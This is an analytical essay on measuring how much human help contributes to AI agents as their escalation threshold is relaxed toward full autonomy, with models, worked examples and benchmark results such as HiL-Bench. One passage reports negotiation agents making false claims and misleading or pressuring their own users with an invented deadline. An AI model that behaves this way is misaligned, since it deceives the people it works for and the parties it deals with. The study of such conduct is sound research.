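# How human-assisted AI agents degrade toward full autonomy as the escalation threshold is relaxed

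## Agents that ask for help, and the threshold that decides when

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps, such as searching the web, running code or sending a message, and chooses each step as it goes. Most current agents run on a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to write text of its own, including plans and commands for other software. Some agents work alone, while others stop at certain points and turn to a person, who may supply a missing fact, correct a plan, approve an action or take over. Turning to a person is called escalation. The escalation rule determines when the agent does this, and it usually contains an adjustable number called the threshold. Relaxing the threshold makes the agent ask less often. If the threshold is relaxed far enough, the agent never asks and is fully autonomous. The difference in success between the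 assisted and autonomous agents measures how much the human's help contributed.

*Requesting Expert Reasoning* (Wang, He and Lu, 2026) describes an agent that plays Minecraft, the block-building video game. The agent splits its task into sub-tasks and counts a sub-task as failed when it runs past a fixed number of steps. A counter, n_fail, tracks consecutive failures, and the agent consults a human expert only when n_fail > n_max. With n_max set to three, it consults the expert on the fourth consecutive failure. Wang, He and Lu write that as n_max goes to infinity, the system "gracefully degrades to the fully autonomous MP5-core baseline". MP5-core is their name for the agent with no human to consult. How reassuring this is depends on what "gracefully" means.

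### Agents, escalation and the case for a threshold

There is no settled definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and compares OpenAI's definition, which stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently, with Anthropic's, which stresses that the language model directs its own process and tool use. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* is concrete enough for practical purposes. It describes an agent as having a model that makes the decisions, tools that let it look things up or change things, and instructions that set its limits. The model runs in a loop until it produces a final answer, hits an error or reaches a maximum number of turns. A chatbot that answers one question and stops does not qualify. The guide also lists the ability to halt on failure and hand control back to the user among an agent's core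 characteristics, so a system that asks for help can still be an agent in the full sense.

How often an agent asks for help is separate from how capable it is. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user, and treat it as a choice developers make. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy, while an agent that has only a calculator but runs unattended in the background has a lot. Everything that follows depends on this separation, because it lets a tester hold the model, tools and tasks fixed and change only how readily the agent turns to a person.

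Escalation also differs from a routine sign-off. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) uses "checkpoint" for a pause that happens at a set step whatever the agent has produced, and "escalation" for a pause that depends on the case. One of its examples is a public body whose agent sorts incoming emails, PDFs and receipts and forwards each to the responsible office. One option was to have an expert confirm every item before it went out. The designers dropped that checkpoint once the sorting was accurate enough, and now only items with a confidence score below a threshold go to an expert. In Safin and Balta's account, the agent itself decides when to stop. Many systems instead use a separate guard program that inspects each proposed action and applies the threshold in the same way.

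DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, give the basic reason for an adjustable threshold: an agent that fails to escalate when it is wrong spreads its errors at scale, and an agent that always escalates saves nobody any work. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that asking more often can also make an agent less safe. Turan imagines two guards for the same coding agent, one sending five actions a day to its human reviewer and the other five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second reviewer is tired and clicks "approve" out of habit, so a dangerous action can slip through. The argument rests on a plausible assumption about reviewers, and Turan offers it as a model that needs a human study. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) likewise warns that very frequent or hurried approval requests can worsen the quality of review and use up time that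 delegation was meant to save.

The usual remedy is to sort actions by whether they need human review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and keeping human review for actions that are irreversible, novel, high-impact or low-confidence. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which every answer gets a confidence score. Answers at or above a single threshold take effect without review, and the rest go to a person. The system's coverage is the share of the workload that passes without review. Moving the threshold changes the coverage, and so changes the mix of errors that get through.

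### Two meanings of graceful degradation

The phrase comes from engineering, where it describes what happens to a system as parts of it fail. In a computer network, according to *Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025), it means that the service loses functions in a controlled way as more machines drop out, instead of collapsing all at once. Car designers aim for something similar when they have a car shut down optional software to keep vital functions running. *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (2023) distinguishes between such a car's survivability, which concerns the functions that remain after a failure, and its performability, which concerns how well and how reliably the system then performs.

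The Minecraft sentence similarly combines a structural claim with a claim about performance. The structural claim is that the agent still works when escalation is off. It accepts every task, plans and acts, but never consults the expert. The performance claim is that success falls slowly as the threshold relaxes, with no sudden drop.

The structural claim is modest, but it does not hold for every agent. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that asks its user for the key to an analysis tool and, if the user has none, reworks the analysis to do without the tool. That agent has a working autonomous version, unlike one that waits at a login page until somebody types a password. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, distinguishes graceful degradation from fail-safe protection, which may end operation completely. A successful emergency dump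 of the particle beam leaves the machine in a controlled condition, but that alone does not justify continuing at reduced performance. An agent that halts whenever nobody answers is closer to the beam dump. Relaxing the threshold is therefore a different experiment from removing the human, because an agent whose escalation rule stops triggering carries on, while one whose rule still triggers after the human leaves may wait forever.

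Let S(θ) be the share of tasks that succeed at threshold setting θ, and S_auto the share that succeed when the agent never escalates. If the structural claim holds, S(θ) equals S_auto at the autonomous end. The claim puts no lower bound on S_auto, which could be zero, and it doesn't determine how S(θ) changes along the way. For example, two agents might both succeed on 90% of tasks with plentiful help and on 60% with none. As the designer relaxes the threshold over six settings, the first loses five points at each, while the second stays at 90% for five settings and loses all thirty points at the sixth. Both fit the structural claim, but a designer who relaxes the threshold by one setting to save some staff time faces very different risks with each. Wang and colleagues report a sharp drop in success on the harder of two test tasks once n_max exceeds three.

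The implication also fails in the other direction. Some networks tolerate the loss of some machines but stop working altogether once fewer than a required minimum, the quorum, are left.

The engineering analogy is limited because computers break by accident, while withdrawing human help is a design decision. Losing a computer also rarely makes the network better, but an agent could succeed more often as it asks for help less often, because the help may have been bad. Feng and colleagues allow that users can introduce errors when the material is too complex for them to follow.

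### Five dials and their autonomous ends

Wang and colleagues count failures, which is a natural trigger. OpenAI's guide also calls for human intervention when an agent fails repeatedly, as well as for high-risk actions, according to Maginative's *How to Build AI Agents*. Other designs use different controls. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's, the agent escalates if its estimated probability of being right, p̂, is below a minimum τ. Turan's guard gives each proposed action a risk score s from 0 to 100 and allows it only if s < θ. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) caps the number of optional questions per task at N. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets the human's overall role on a five-level scale that starts with the agent alone.

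| Dial | When the agent escalates | How to relax it | Fully autonomous end | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted failures, n_max | Consecutive failures exceed n_max | Raise it | Infinity | Wang and colleagues |
| Minimum confidence for acting alone, τ | Estimated chance of being right is below τ | Lower it | Zero | DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju |
| Risk score that requires approval, θ | The action scores θ or more | Raise it | Above the maximum score | Turan |
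| Question budget, N | The agent has a question and budget left | Lower it | Zero | Zhang and colleagues |
| Level of human involvement | The policy for that level calls for it | Lower it | None | Wu and colleagues |

Raising the threshold makes an agent ask for help less often if the threshold is a failure count, but more often if it is a minimum confidence, which can cause confusion when comparing results. The exact inequality also matters. On Turan's scale, a threshold of θ = 100 still stops an action with a score of 100, so full autonomy needs a threshold above the top of the scale.

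A question budget differs from the others because it limits the number of questions the agent may ask, N, but lets the agent choose which ones. Raising N from three to ten changes nothing for an agent that would never ask more than two. Zhang and colleagues exempt exchanges that the service's policy requires, such as identity checks and mandatory confirmations, so their "No-ask" agent (N = 0) loses only its optional questions and may still exchange messages with its user. Whether that agent counts as fully autonomous depends on what one wants to measure. I would say it does not if the mandatory confirmation is the oversight being studied.

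The level of human involvement is the coarsest setting. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), each level has its own instructions to the agent, channels to the human and division of authority. Moving down a level changes all three at once, so a drop in success may have more than one cause.

Real systems often combine several conditions for escalating. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which the agent escalates if its estimated chance of success falls below a confidence threshold, the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. If the confidence threshold is set to zero, the agent still asks before taking a listed action, such as deleting a file. To make the agent fully autonomous, the tester must also empty the list and remove the spending limit. Varying only the confidence threshold measures how much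 the confidence test contributes while the other two conditions are in place.

### The terms of the measurement

The remaining definitions use an example from Wu and colleagues' benchmark. A traveller asks an agent to move a booking to the cheapest flight on the following day, and wants economy but does not mention it. Without asking, the agent keeps the original business cabin and changes the booking without permission. If it can ask, it learns that the traveller wants economy and gets approval before changing the booking.

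Suppose an airline tries such an agent on 100 requests, with invented numbers. The agent, its escalation rule and the employee or traveller who answers it together form the assisted system, and it gets 90 bookings right. The same agent on the same 100 requests, never escalating, is the autonomous baseline, and it gets 60 right. The value of oversight is the difference:

V(θ) = S(θ) − S_auto = 90% − 60% = 30 percentage points.

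That difference is the number of rescues, bookings that fail without help and succeed with it, minus the number of disruptions, bookings that succeed without help and fail with it. A difference of 30 could come from 33 rescues and 3 disruptions, or from 30 rescues and no disruptions.

The human load is the work people did to gain those 30 points. If they answered 50 questions at 20 seconds each, the load was 50 questions, or about 17 minutes. Load can also be measured by the number of steps a human carries out or the human's share of the running time. Lassiter and Bent list a human intervention rate, the share of tasks in which a supervisor has to step in. The choice of unit can change the conclusion, because some questions demand more than others. Zhang and colleagues contrast two agents that each ask a customer one question. The first asks the customer to confirm their only order, and the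 second proposes a replacement that only the customer can approve.

If the airline repeats the trial with budgets of three, two, one and zero questions and gets success rates of 90%, 88%, 80% and 60%, those four points form the degradation curve, which plots success against the threshold, or against human load, as the agent escalates less and finally not at all. Going from one question to none lowers success by 20 percentage points, while going from three to one lowers it by only 10.

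Feng and colleagues propose testing the settings in the opposite order. Their "assisted evaluation" starts with no user involvement and adds more each round until the agent reaches a chosen success rate, T. This finds the least help needed to reach T and can save money by stopping early. A full curve also covers the settings past that point, where extra help may barely improve results or even worsen them.

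Whichever direction the tester moves the threshold, they first need to establish whether the system at the autonomous end is the same as the baseline agent, and how well that agent performs in a fair test. They then need to measure where success falls, how steeply, and how much human effort each setting uses. Average success can hide tasks that the agent fails only when it gets help, so the tester also needs to know which tasks changed from failure to success and which did the reverse. Many benchmarks simulate the user with a language model, and in each case it remains an open question whether real people, who get tired and make mistakes, would produce the same results. A designer needs these answers to choose a threshold that balances the harm from errors against the demand on people's attention. That threshold must also keep working after deployment, as the tasks, the agent and the people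 answering it change.

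## Checking that the assisted system becomes the autonomous agent in the limit

Wang and colleagues do not prove that their Minecraft agent becomes its autonomous baseline in the limit. A proof takes only a few lines, but it requires two conditions, either of which can fail. First, the assisted and autonomous agents must behave identically until the first question. Second, either every run must end or a late success must count for less than an early one.

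### The gap between the two systems

An evaluator can run the same task twice, once with the assisted system and once with the autonomous baseline, using the same random seeds for the model and the world in both runs. The seeds matter because a language model picks each word partly by chance, and the task may also involve chance, such as a newly generated Minecraft world. With the seeds fixed, the two runs match step for step until the assisted agent first escalates. If it never escalates, they match to the end and have the same result.

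Any difference in success therefore comes from the runs that escalate. Let e(θ) be the share of runs that escalate at threshold θ. On those runs, let a be the success rate with help, and b the success rate of the autonomous agent on the same tasks with the same draws. The value of oversight is then

V(θ) = S(θ) − S_auto = e(θ) × (a − b).

The gap equals the share of runs that escalate, e(θ), times the average gain from help in those runs. Since a and b both lie between 0 and 1, the gap can't exceed e(θ) in either direction. If an agent escalates in 2% of runs, human help can raise or lower its success rate by at most two percentage points.

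In the invented airline trial of 100 booking changes, suppose the 50 questions came from 50 different bookings and both systems get 45 of the other 50 right. Of the 50 escalated bookings, the assisted system gets 45 right and the autonomous agent gets 15 right. Help therefore raises accuracy on those bookings by 60 percentage points. Since they make up 50% of all bookings, the value of oversight is 50% of 60, or 30 points.

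Cryptographers use the same reasoning to compare two versions of an attack on a cipher. Shoup (2004), in *Sequences of Games*, shows that if the two versions run identically unless some event F happens, their chances of success differ by at most the probability of F. He calls this the Difference Lemma. When comparing the assisted system with the autonomous agent, F is the assisted system's first escalation.

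Shoup also points out that one can calculate the probability of F in whichever version is more convenient. A tester can therefore run the autonomous agent alone and have the escalation rule log when it would have triggered, without interrupting the agent. With a failure counter, the longest streak of failures in each run gives e(θ) for every threshold, before anyone has paid a human to answer. The log also tightens the bound. In the airline's case, it would show 50 flagged bookings, 15 of which the agent gets right unaided. Help could correct at most 35 bookings and ruin at most 15, so the value of oversight is between −15 and +35 points, whoever answers the questions.

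The equation also holds on average with independent draws, as long as the agent is equally likely to take each course of action up to the first escalation. With independent draws, however, some tasks change from failure to success by luck alone, and sharing the draws removes this noise. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) describes a way to make even different language models share a source of randomness. On several benchmarks, this method needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions.

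### Where a time limit puts the autonomous end

The assisted system matches the baseline at any threshold where no run escalates. If the agent escalates based on a count of consecutive failures, a limit on run length guarantees that a finite threshold is enough. Suppose a run lasts at most M steps and each failure uses at least m of them. The agent asks for help only after n_max + 1 consecutive failures, which take at least (n_max + 1) × m steps. If n_max is at least M/m, the run ends before the agent can ask.

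For example, an agent with 1,000 steps per task and at least 100 steps per failure is fully autonomous at n_max = 10. Setting n_max to 50 or infinity gives the same system, so testing those settings too would waste money. In the Minecraft agent, the step limit on each sub-task supplies m, but the experimenter would still need a limit on the whole run to supply M.

Most other escalation parameters are designed to have a finite setting at which the agent is fully autonomous. However, a sweep of confidence thresholds may never reach the autonomous baseline if the agent still asks questions at the loosest threshold in the sweep.

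### The jump without a time limit

Without a time limit, an agent might complete 70% of its tasks at the first attempt and, on the other 30%, repeat the same mistake forever unless a human corrects it, which a human can always do. With n_max at three, the agent asks for help after four failures and succeeds. With n_max at three million, it takes far longer but still eventually asks and succeeds. Its success rate is 100% at every finite threshold and 70% when the threshold is infinite.

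This follows from the gap equation. At every finite threshold, 30% of runs escalate and help adds 100 points in each of them, so the gap stays at 30 points and drops to zero only when the threshold is infinite. The structural claim is still true, since the agent at infinity is the autonomous agent. However, performance at finite thresholds does not indicate how that agent will perform.

The jump disappears if a late success is worth less than an early one, for example if a success after t steps is worth γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. If each failure takes ten steps and γ is 0.99, a rescue at n_max = 3 comes after 40 steps and keeps 67% of its value. At n_max = 20 it keeps 12%, and at n_max = 50 only 0.6%. The gap between the two systems shrinks from 20 points to 3.6 to 0.2, and goes to zero as n_max grows.

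The relevant property is what game theorists call continuity at infinity, which means that actions in the distant future have a negligible effect on the payoff (Capucci, Ghani and colleagues, 2021, *Infinite Horizon Extensive Form Games, Coalgebraically*). Raising n_max from 1,000 to infinity changes only what the agent does after its 1,001st consecutive failure, which hardly affects the payoff if future rewards are discounted. A cost of delay has the same effect if a finished task eventually becomes worth no more than an unfinished one, as when a traveller's new booking comes through after the plane has left.

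A result from robotics gives a similar guarantee for discounted rewards, with the roles of human and machine reversed. McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, study a human pilot whose machine copilot overrides an action only when it estimates that its own would be better for every goal the pilot might have. The baseline here is the human alone. Writing J for the expected discounted reward, they prove that

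J(assisted) ≥ J(pilot) − β × R × [γ/(1 − γ)]² × D.

β is the rate of intervention, weighted by how much the copilot's and pilot's choices differ. R is the range of possible rewards per step, and D, which is at most 2, is the average difference between their choices. As β goes to zero, the penalty vanishes, and the assisted pilot does at least as well as the pilot alone.

This bound is weaker than the gap equation in two ways. It limits the harm from intervention but not the benefit, so it doesn't show that the two systems converge. It also becomes uninformative as γ approaches 1. Suppose the copilot intervenes at a rate of 1% and D is 2. With γ at 0.9, the penalty is at most 1.6R, while total rewards can differ by up to 10R. With γ at 0.99, the penalty limit rises to 196R, but total rewards can differ by at most 100R, so the bound guarantees nothing.

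In the experiments, the selective copilot did not interfere with a good pilot. A simulated expert landed a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander in 100% of trials, both alone and with the selective copilot, but in 93.3% with a copilot that adjusted every action.

### A model with ten attempts

Real experiments end, so a tester never sees the pure jump. But a long time limit can produce something close to it, as it does in a small model.

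Suppose half of all tasks contain a gap that only a human can fill, such as a missing password. Every attempt fails until the human fills it. On all other attempts, the agent has a 50% chance of success. The agent gets ten attempts per task and asks the human for help after more than n failures in a row, if it has attempts left. A single answer permanently fills the gap if there is one, and otherwise changes nothing.

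On a task without a gap, the agent fails only if all ten attempts fail, so its success rate is 1 − (1/2)^10, or 99.9%, whatever the threshold. On a task with a gap, the first n + 1 attempts always fail and 9 − n remain after the answer, so the success rate is 1 − (1/2)^(9−n). The overall success rate is the average of the two. The agent asks a question on every task with a gap as long as n is eight or less. On a task without a gap, it asks only if its first n + 1 attempts all fail, which has probability (1/2)^(n+1).

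| Permitted failures, n | Success | Tasks that escalate | Value of oversight (points) | Average gain per escalated task (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 75% | 49.9 | 67 |
| 3 | 99.2% | 53% | 49.2 | 93 |
| 7 | 87.5% | 50% | 37.5 | 75 |
| 8 | 75% | 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 9 | 50% | 0% | 0 | none |

Relaxing the threshold from n = 0 to n = 3 eliminates 22 questions per hundred tasks and lowers success by less than one point, because the agent stops asking about tasks it would soon have solved alone. After that, almost no unnecessary questions remain. Going from n = 7 to n = 8 eliminates about one question per thousand tasks but lowers success by 12.5 points. The human still answers nearly as often, but too late for the agent to make good use of the answer. At n = 9, the tenth failure uses up the last attempt, so the agent never asks and the remaining benefit of assistance disappears.

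Human load therefore falls early and then levels off, while success holds steady and then drops sharply. Wang and colleagues saw a similar plateau in Minecraft, where human time on the harder task levelled off at about 50 to 60 seconds. In the model, the plateau reflects the share of tasks with a gap and doesn't indicate how close the drop in success is.

Giving the agent more attempts moves the drop in success to a larger n but doesn't make it more gradual. If the agent has 20 attempts, success stays above 99.9% for every n from zero to five. A tester who stopped at five might conclude that the human contributes almost nothing, even though the autonomous agent would fail half the tasks. With unlimited attempts, success is 100% at every finite n and 50% at infinity, so the same jump appears again.

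The shape depends on the model's assumptions that the human always knows the answer and never does harm, and that each task either needs help or gets no benefit from it. If human answers sometimes spoiled a task, the average gain would be smaller and could be negative.

### Asking less because the agent has learned

Relaxing a threshold reduces the help an agent gets without replacing it. An agent that remembers the answers it gets can also ask less and less often, but its performance may approach the human's instead of falling back to the baseline. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that this is possible under certain conditions in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*.

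In the model, the agent sees an input at each of T steps and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff for a step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, at that step. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe across all T steps. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of doing so minus its own. As T grows, the regret and the share of steps at which the agent asks for help both go to zero.

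The algorithm keeps a weighted list of candidate policies, which are rules for choosing an action from an input. It occasionally queries the mentor at random and gives less weight to policies that would have chosen a different action from the mentor's. It also queries the mentor whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the action the algorithm is about to take. The random queries keep mistakes rare, and the queries about unfamiliar inputs limit the damage from each mistake.

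The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy, which need not be the best one, and the agent knows a class of policies that contains it.
- That class is simple enough to learn. Either it has finite Littlestone dimension, a measure of how hard it is to learn when an adversary picks the inputs, or it has finite VC dimension, a less demanding measure, and the inputs are "smooth", so that the adversary cannot concentrate them too tightly.
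- The mentor's answers carry over to similar inputs. Using the answer for input x′ on input x changes the payoff by at most L times the distance between them, for some constant L. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization.
- There are finitely many actions.

The agent never observes its payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers. If the class of policies is too complex, the result reverses, and in the worst case any agent whose share of questions goes to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

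Even when the assumptions hold, the agent may become self-sufficient very slowly. For inputs with k dimensions, the bound on the number of questions over T steps grows roughly as T^((4k+1)/(4k+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound allows about 100,000 questions in a million steps when k is 1 and about 720,000 when k is 10. The total may also keep growing as the rate falls, so the agent may never stop asking questions.

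*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must earn high rewards where some actions close off options forever. In its "Heaven or Hell" example, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that has no prior knowledge and never asks for help cannot tell which is which, but one answer from a good mentor is enough to identify the better action. An agent that asks very rarely may therefore do far better than one that has never asked.

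The agent's memory has to stay fixed during a threshold sweep. If the agent carries answers from one task to the next, its later runs no longer match the autonomous baseline, even when it asks no questions. A drop in questions could then come from either the looser threshold or what the agent has learned.

### What breaks the equivalence in practice

The gap equation assumes that the possibility of help changes nothing until the agent asks. This assumption can fail if the instructions mention a human, if the agent can see a tool for asking, or if an additional model runs from the start.

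The bound provides a test for this, because two systems whose success rates differ by more than the share of runs that escalate, chance aside, must already have differed before the first escalation. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with lookup and calculation tools that makes the test easy to apply. They asked six language models 500 questions that the models could answer from memory, first with no tool and then with a related but unnecessary one, such as a weather lookup for general questions about weather. Across all models, correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%.

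| Model | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool available | Fall (points) | Trials that used the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 76.0 | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 40.2 | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 34.2 | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 56.8 | 76.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 1.2 | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | −0.4 | 16.0% |

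All three Gemini models fail the test. Flash-Lite used the weather tool in only 7.8% of trials, so using it could explain at most 7.8 points of the 76-point fall. Without the tool, Flash-Lite correctly identified an anemometer, an instrument that measures wind speed, but with the tool available, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Llama passes the test, but the mere presence of the tool may still have had an effect, because Llama used the tool so often that almost any fall would be within the bound.

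These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and a weather lookup may affect an agent differently from a tool for asking a human. Still, a tester should not assume that an unused "ask a human" tool is harmless. The safest baseline removes the tool and every mention of a human. A second run that keeps both, but uses a threshold that never triggers, shows how much their presence matters. Wording can also make a large difference. When Paturi and colleagues added one sentence about the tool's scope to the instructions, Flash-Lite's score rose from 23.4% to 64.4%.

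Equal success rates don't guarantee equal behaviour, either. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 11,200 negotiations between agents, across eight models and seven games. Agents with an interactive user, played by a language model, earned 13.7% more on average than agents with written instructions alone. The gain disappeared (−0.3%) with a passive user who sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you". A tester who compared only payouts would have concluded that the passive user made no difference.

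Yet having a user roughly doubled the rate at which agents misbehaved towards the other party, for example by making false claims about the state of the negotiation. Agents also misled or pressured their own users in 14.3% of games. One told its user that it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. Pan and colleagues found that these effects persisted with the passive user and after controlling for conversation length. A passive user still replies, so this setting only approximates an escalation rule that never triggers, but the results suggest comparing transcripts as well as scores.

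*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) provides weaker evidence, from database tasks with and without a tool for asking a human. It reports that the tool "reshapes failure topology", meaning that it changes how agents fail as well as how often. Without human access, 56% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's tool-use failures were cases where it never made the crucial call. With access, 82.4% were calls with the wrong content. However, the number of wrong calls also fell, from 19 to 14, and their share rose only because missing calls fell much more, from 28 to 3. Because the agent could get real answers, the comparison can't separate the effect of having the tool from the effect of the help.

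A helper model affects the limit only if it runs before the first escalation. Wang and colleagues add a second language model that questions the expert and turns the answers into a plan, but it runs only once the failure counter exceeds n_max. If n_max is infinite, the helper never runs, so the assisted system is still equivalent to the autonomous agent. At finite thresholds, the value of oversight includes the helper's reasoning as well as the expert's knowledge. If a designer had the helper review every plan from the start, the limit would be the agent plus its helper, which might outperform the original agent even with no human involved.

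Training may make an agent dependent on help. The baseline could then be either the trained agent with escalation turned off or the original model, which never learned to ask. If training has weakened the agent's unaided work, the trained agent performs worse than the original model when working alone, and part of the human's apparent value comes from repairing that damage.

*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) tests for this kind of dependence with software tools. Its training method, CARL, teaches models when to use a tool. With the tools removed, the trained models scored within 0.3 points of the original models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so dependence is not inevitable. But an agent that learns to pass its hardest cases to a person may get less practice at those cases, and standard mathematics problems would not reveal any resulting loss of skill.

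## Measuring the autonomous baseline

Any error in the autonomous baseline causes an equal error in the measured value of oversight. If a badly worded prompt cuts the airline agent's unaided score from 60 bookings to 50, human help appears to add 40 bookings instead of 30, although the help is no better. The unaided score depends on what the agent knows at the start, its tools, its instructions about people and how long it may run. A tester has to choose all of these, and a single baseline can't show which of them matter.

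### Four reference conditions

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the airline gets 90 of its 100 bookings right in the assisted condition and also runs the same requests under four other conditions.

| Condition | Bookings right | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| No way to ask | 60 | What the agent achieves alone |
| A way to ask that the agent never uses | 57 | The effect of the tool's mere presence |
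| All missing information supplied at the start | 93 | Failures caused by missing information |
| Employee working without the agent | 97 | Whether the agent improves on the person |

The first two rows differ by three bookings because an unused tool can distract an agent, as Paturi and colleagues found with weather lookups. Oversight adds 33 points when measured from 57, but three of those only make up for that distraction. The better baseline is 60 for an airline deciding whether to build escalation at all, and 57 for one that already runs the assisted system and wants to forecast what happens when the threshold stops triggering.

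Some agents work autonomously even when testers let them ask for help. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave coding agents either a complete bug report or a vague summary of one, and encouraged them, in three increasingly emphatic wordings, to ask questions. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question under any of the three wordings. When an agent never asks, its "assisted" score is a baseline score and doesn't show how useful an answer would have been.

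Giving the agent all the information at the start lets us separate its failures by cause. In the airline's case, missing information accounts for 33 lost bookings (93 − 60). The assisted agent still loses three (93 − 90) because it asks too little, asks badly or misuses the answers. A person might raise the agent's result above 93, because they can correct a wrong plan or veto a bad action as well as supply facts.

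Testers leave out the employee's own score more often than any other score. Here it shows that the assisted system makes more mistakes than the employee would make alone, so the argument for using the agent has to be that it saves time. A tester who knew only that help adds 30 points would miss this. In the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, human judges compare each piece of the agent's work with one that a paid professional produced, as Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains. Testers also have to choose which human to compare the agent with. Epoch AI plots agents' scores on a card game beside those of both its best and its average human participants, and an agent could easily score between the two.

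### HiL-Bench

The data and evaluation company Scale AI released *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* in April 2026. It tests each agent with no way to ask questions, with full information, and with a tool for asking questions that the agent may use or ignore. Half of its 300 tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, where the agent changes real software to pass a set of tests. The other half come from BIRD, where the agent turns an English question into a database query.

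Trained annotators put three to five gaps into each task, for a total of 1,131. In 42% of the gaps a necessary fact is missing, in 36% the request has several reasonable readings, and in 22% two instructions contradict each other. One database task, for example, is to count "quick pit stops", but the request doesn't define quick. Most gaps become apparent only after the agent starts working. Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the gaps when it could read the database requests but not inspect the databases, and 61% when it had full access.

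The language model Llama 3.3 70B plays the human. It compares each question with the task's list of gaps. If the question targets one of them, the model returns the stored answer; otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". It treats a very broad question as irrelevant and resolves at most one gap per question, so an agent cannot get everything by asking what else it should know.

The benchmark scores the questions as well as the finished work. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that its questions resolve. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

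Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If an agent asks 50 questions on a task with five gaps, and four of those questions each resolve a different gap, its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so an agent can't earn a high score by asking about everything.

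However, Ask-F1 can't substitute for measuring the value of oversight. An agent that asks a single good question about the same task has 100% precision and 20% recall, for an Ask-F1 of 33%. That is more than twice the other agent's score, even though it leaves four gaps unresolved instead of one. The formula fixes the relative weight of wasted questions and unresolved gaps, and a business might well prefer a different weighting.

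For finished work the benchmark uses pass@3, the share of tasks on which at least one of three runs succeeds. The paper's table gives these results:

| Model | Database: full information | Database: may ask | Database: Ask-F1 | Coding: full information | Coding: may ask | Coding: Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
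| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

Scale AI's announcement of *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives the best scores with asking as 38% and 12%, slightly different from the 39.3% and 9.4% in the table. Either way, every model lost more than 50 points when it had to work out for itself what to ask. On coding tasks, Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate of the four models but the lowest Ask-F1, which is another reason to keep the two measures separate.

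Part of the loss comes from the all-or-nothing scoring, since the designers chose gaps that each block a correct solution. Suppose an agent resolves each of four gaps independently with a probability of 61%, about Opus 4.6's recall on database tasks. It would resolve all four in only 14% of runs, and at least once in three runs on 36% of tasks, which is close to Opus 4.6's actual 39.3%. The match may be partly luck, because real gaps differ in difficulty, but a moderate rate of missed gaps can turn into a very low rate of finished tasks.

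These scores are already old. In early December 2026, the leaderboard of *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* showed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.33%, apparently also on pass@3. The best agents that have to ask for missing information now do about as well as the April models did with full information. However, a trend drawn between the two sets of scores may be unreliable. Opus 4.6 has 24% for both domains combined in the paper and 38.33% on the leaderboard, while GPT-5.4 rose only from 9% to 9.67%, so something other than the models may have changed.

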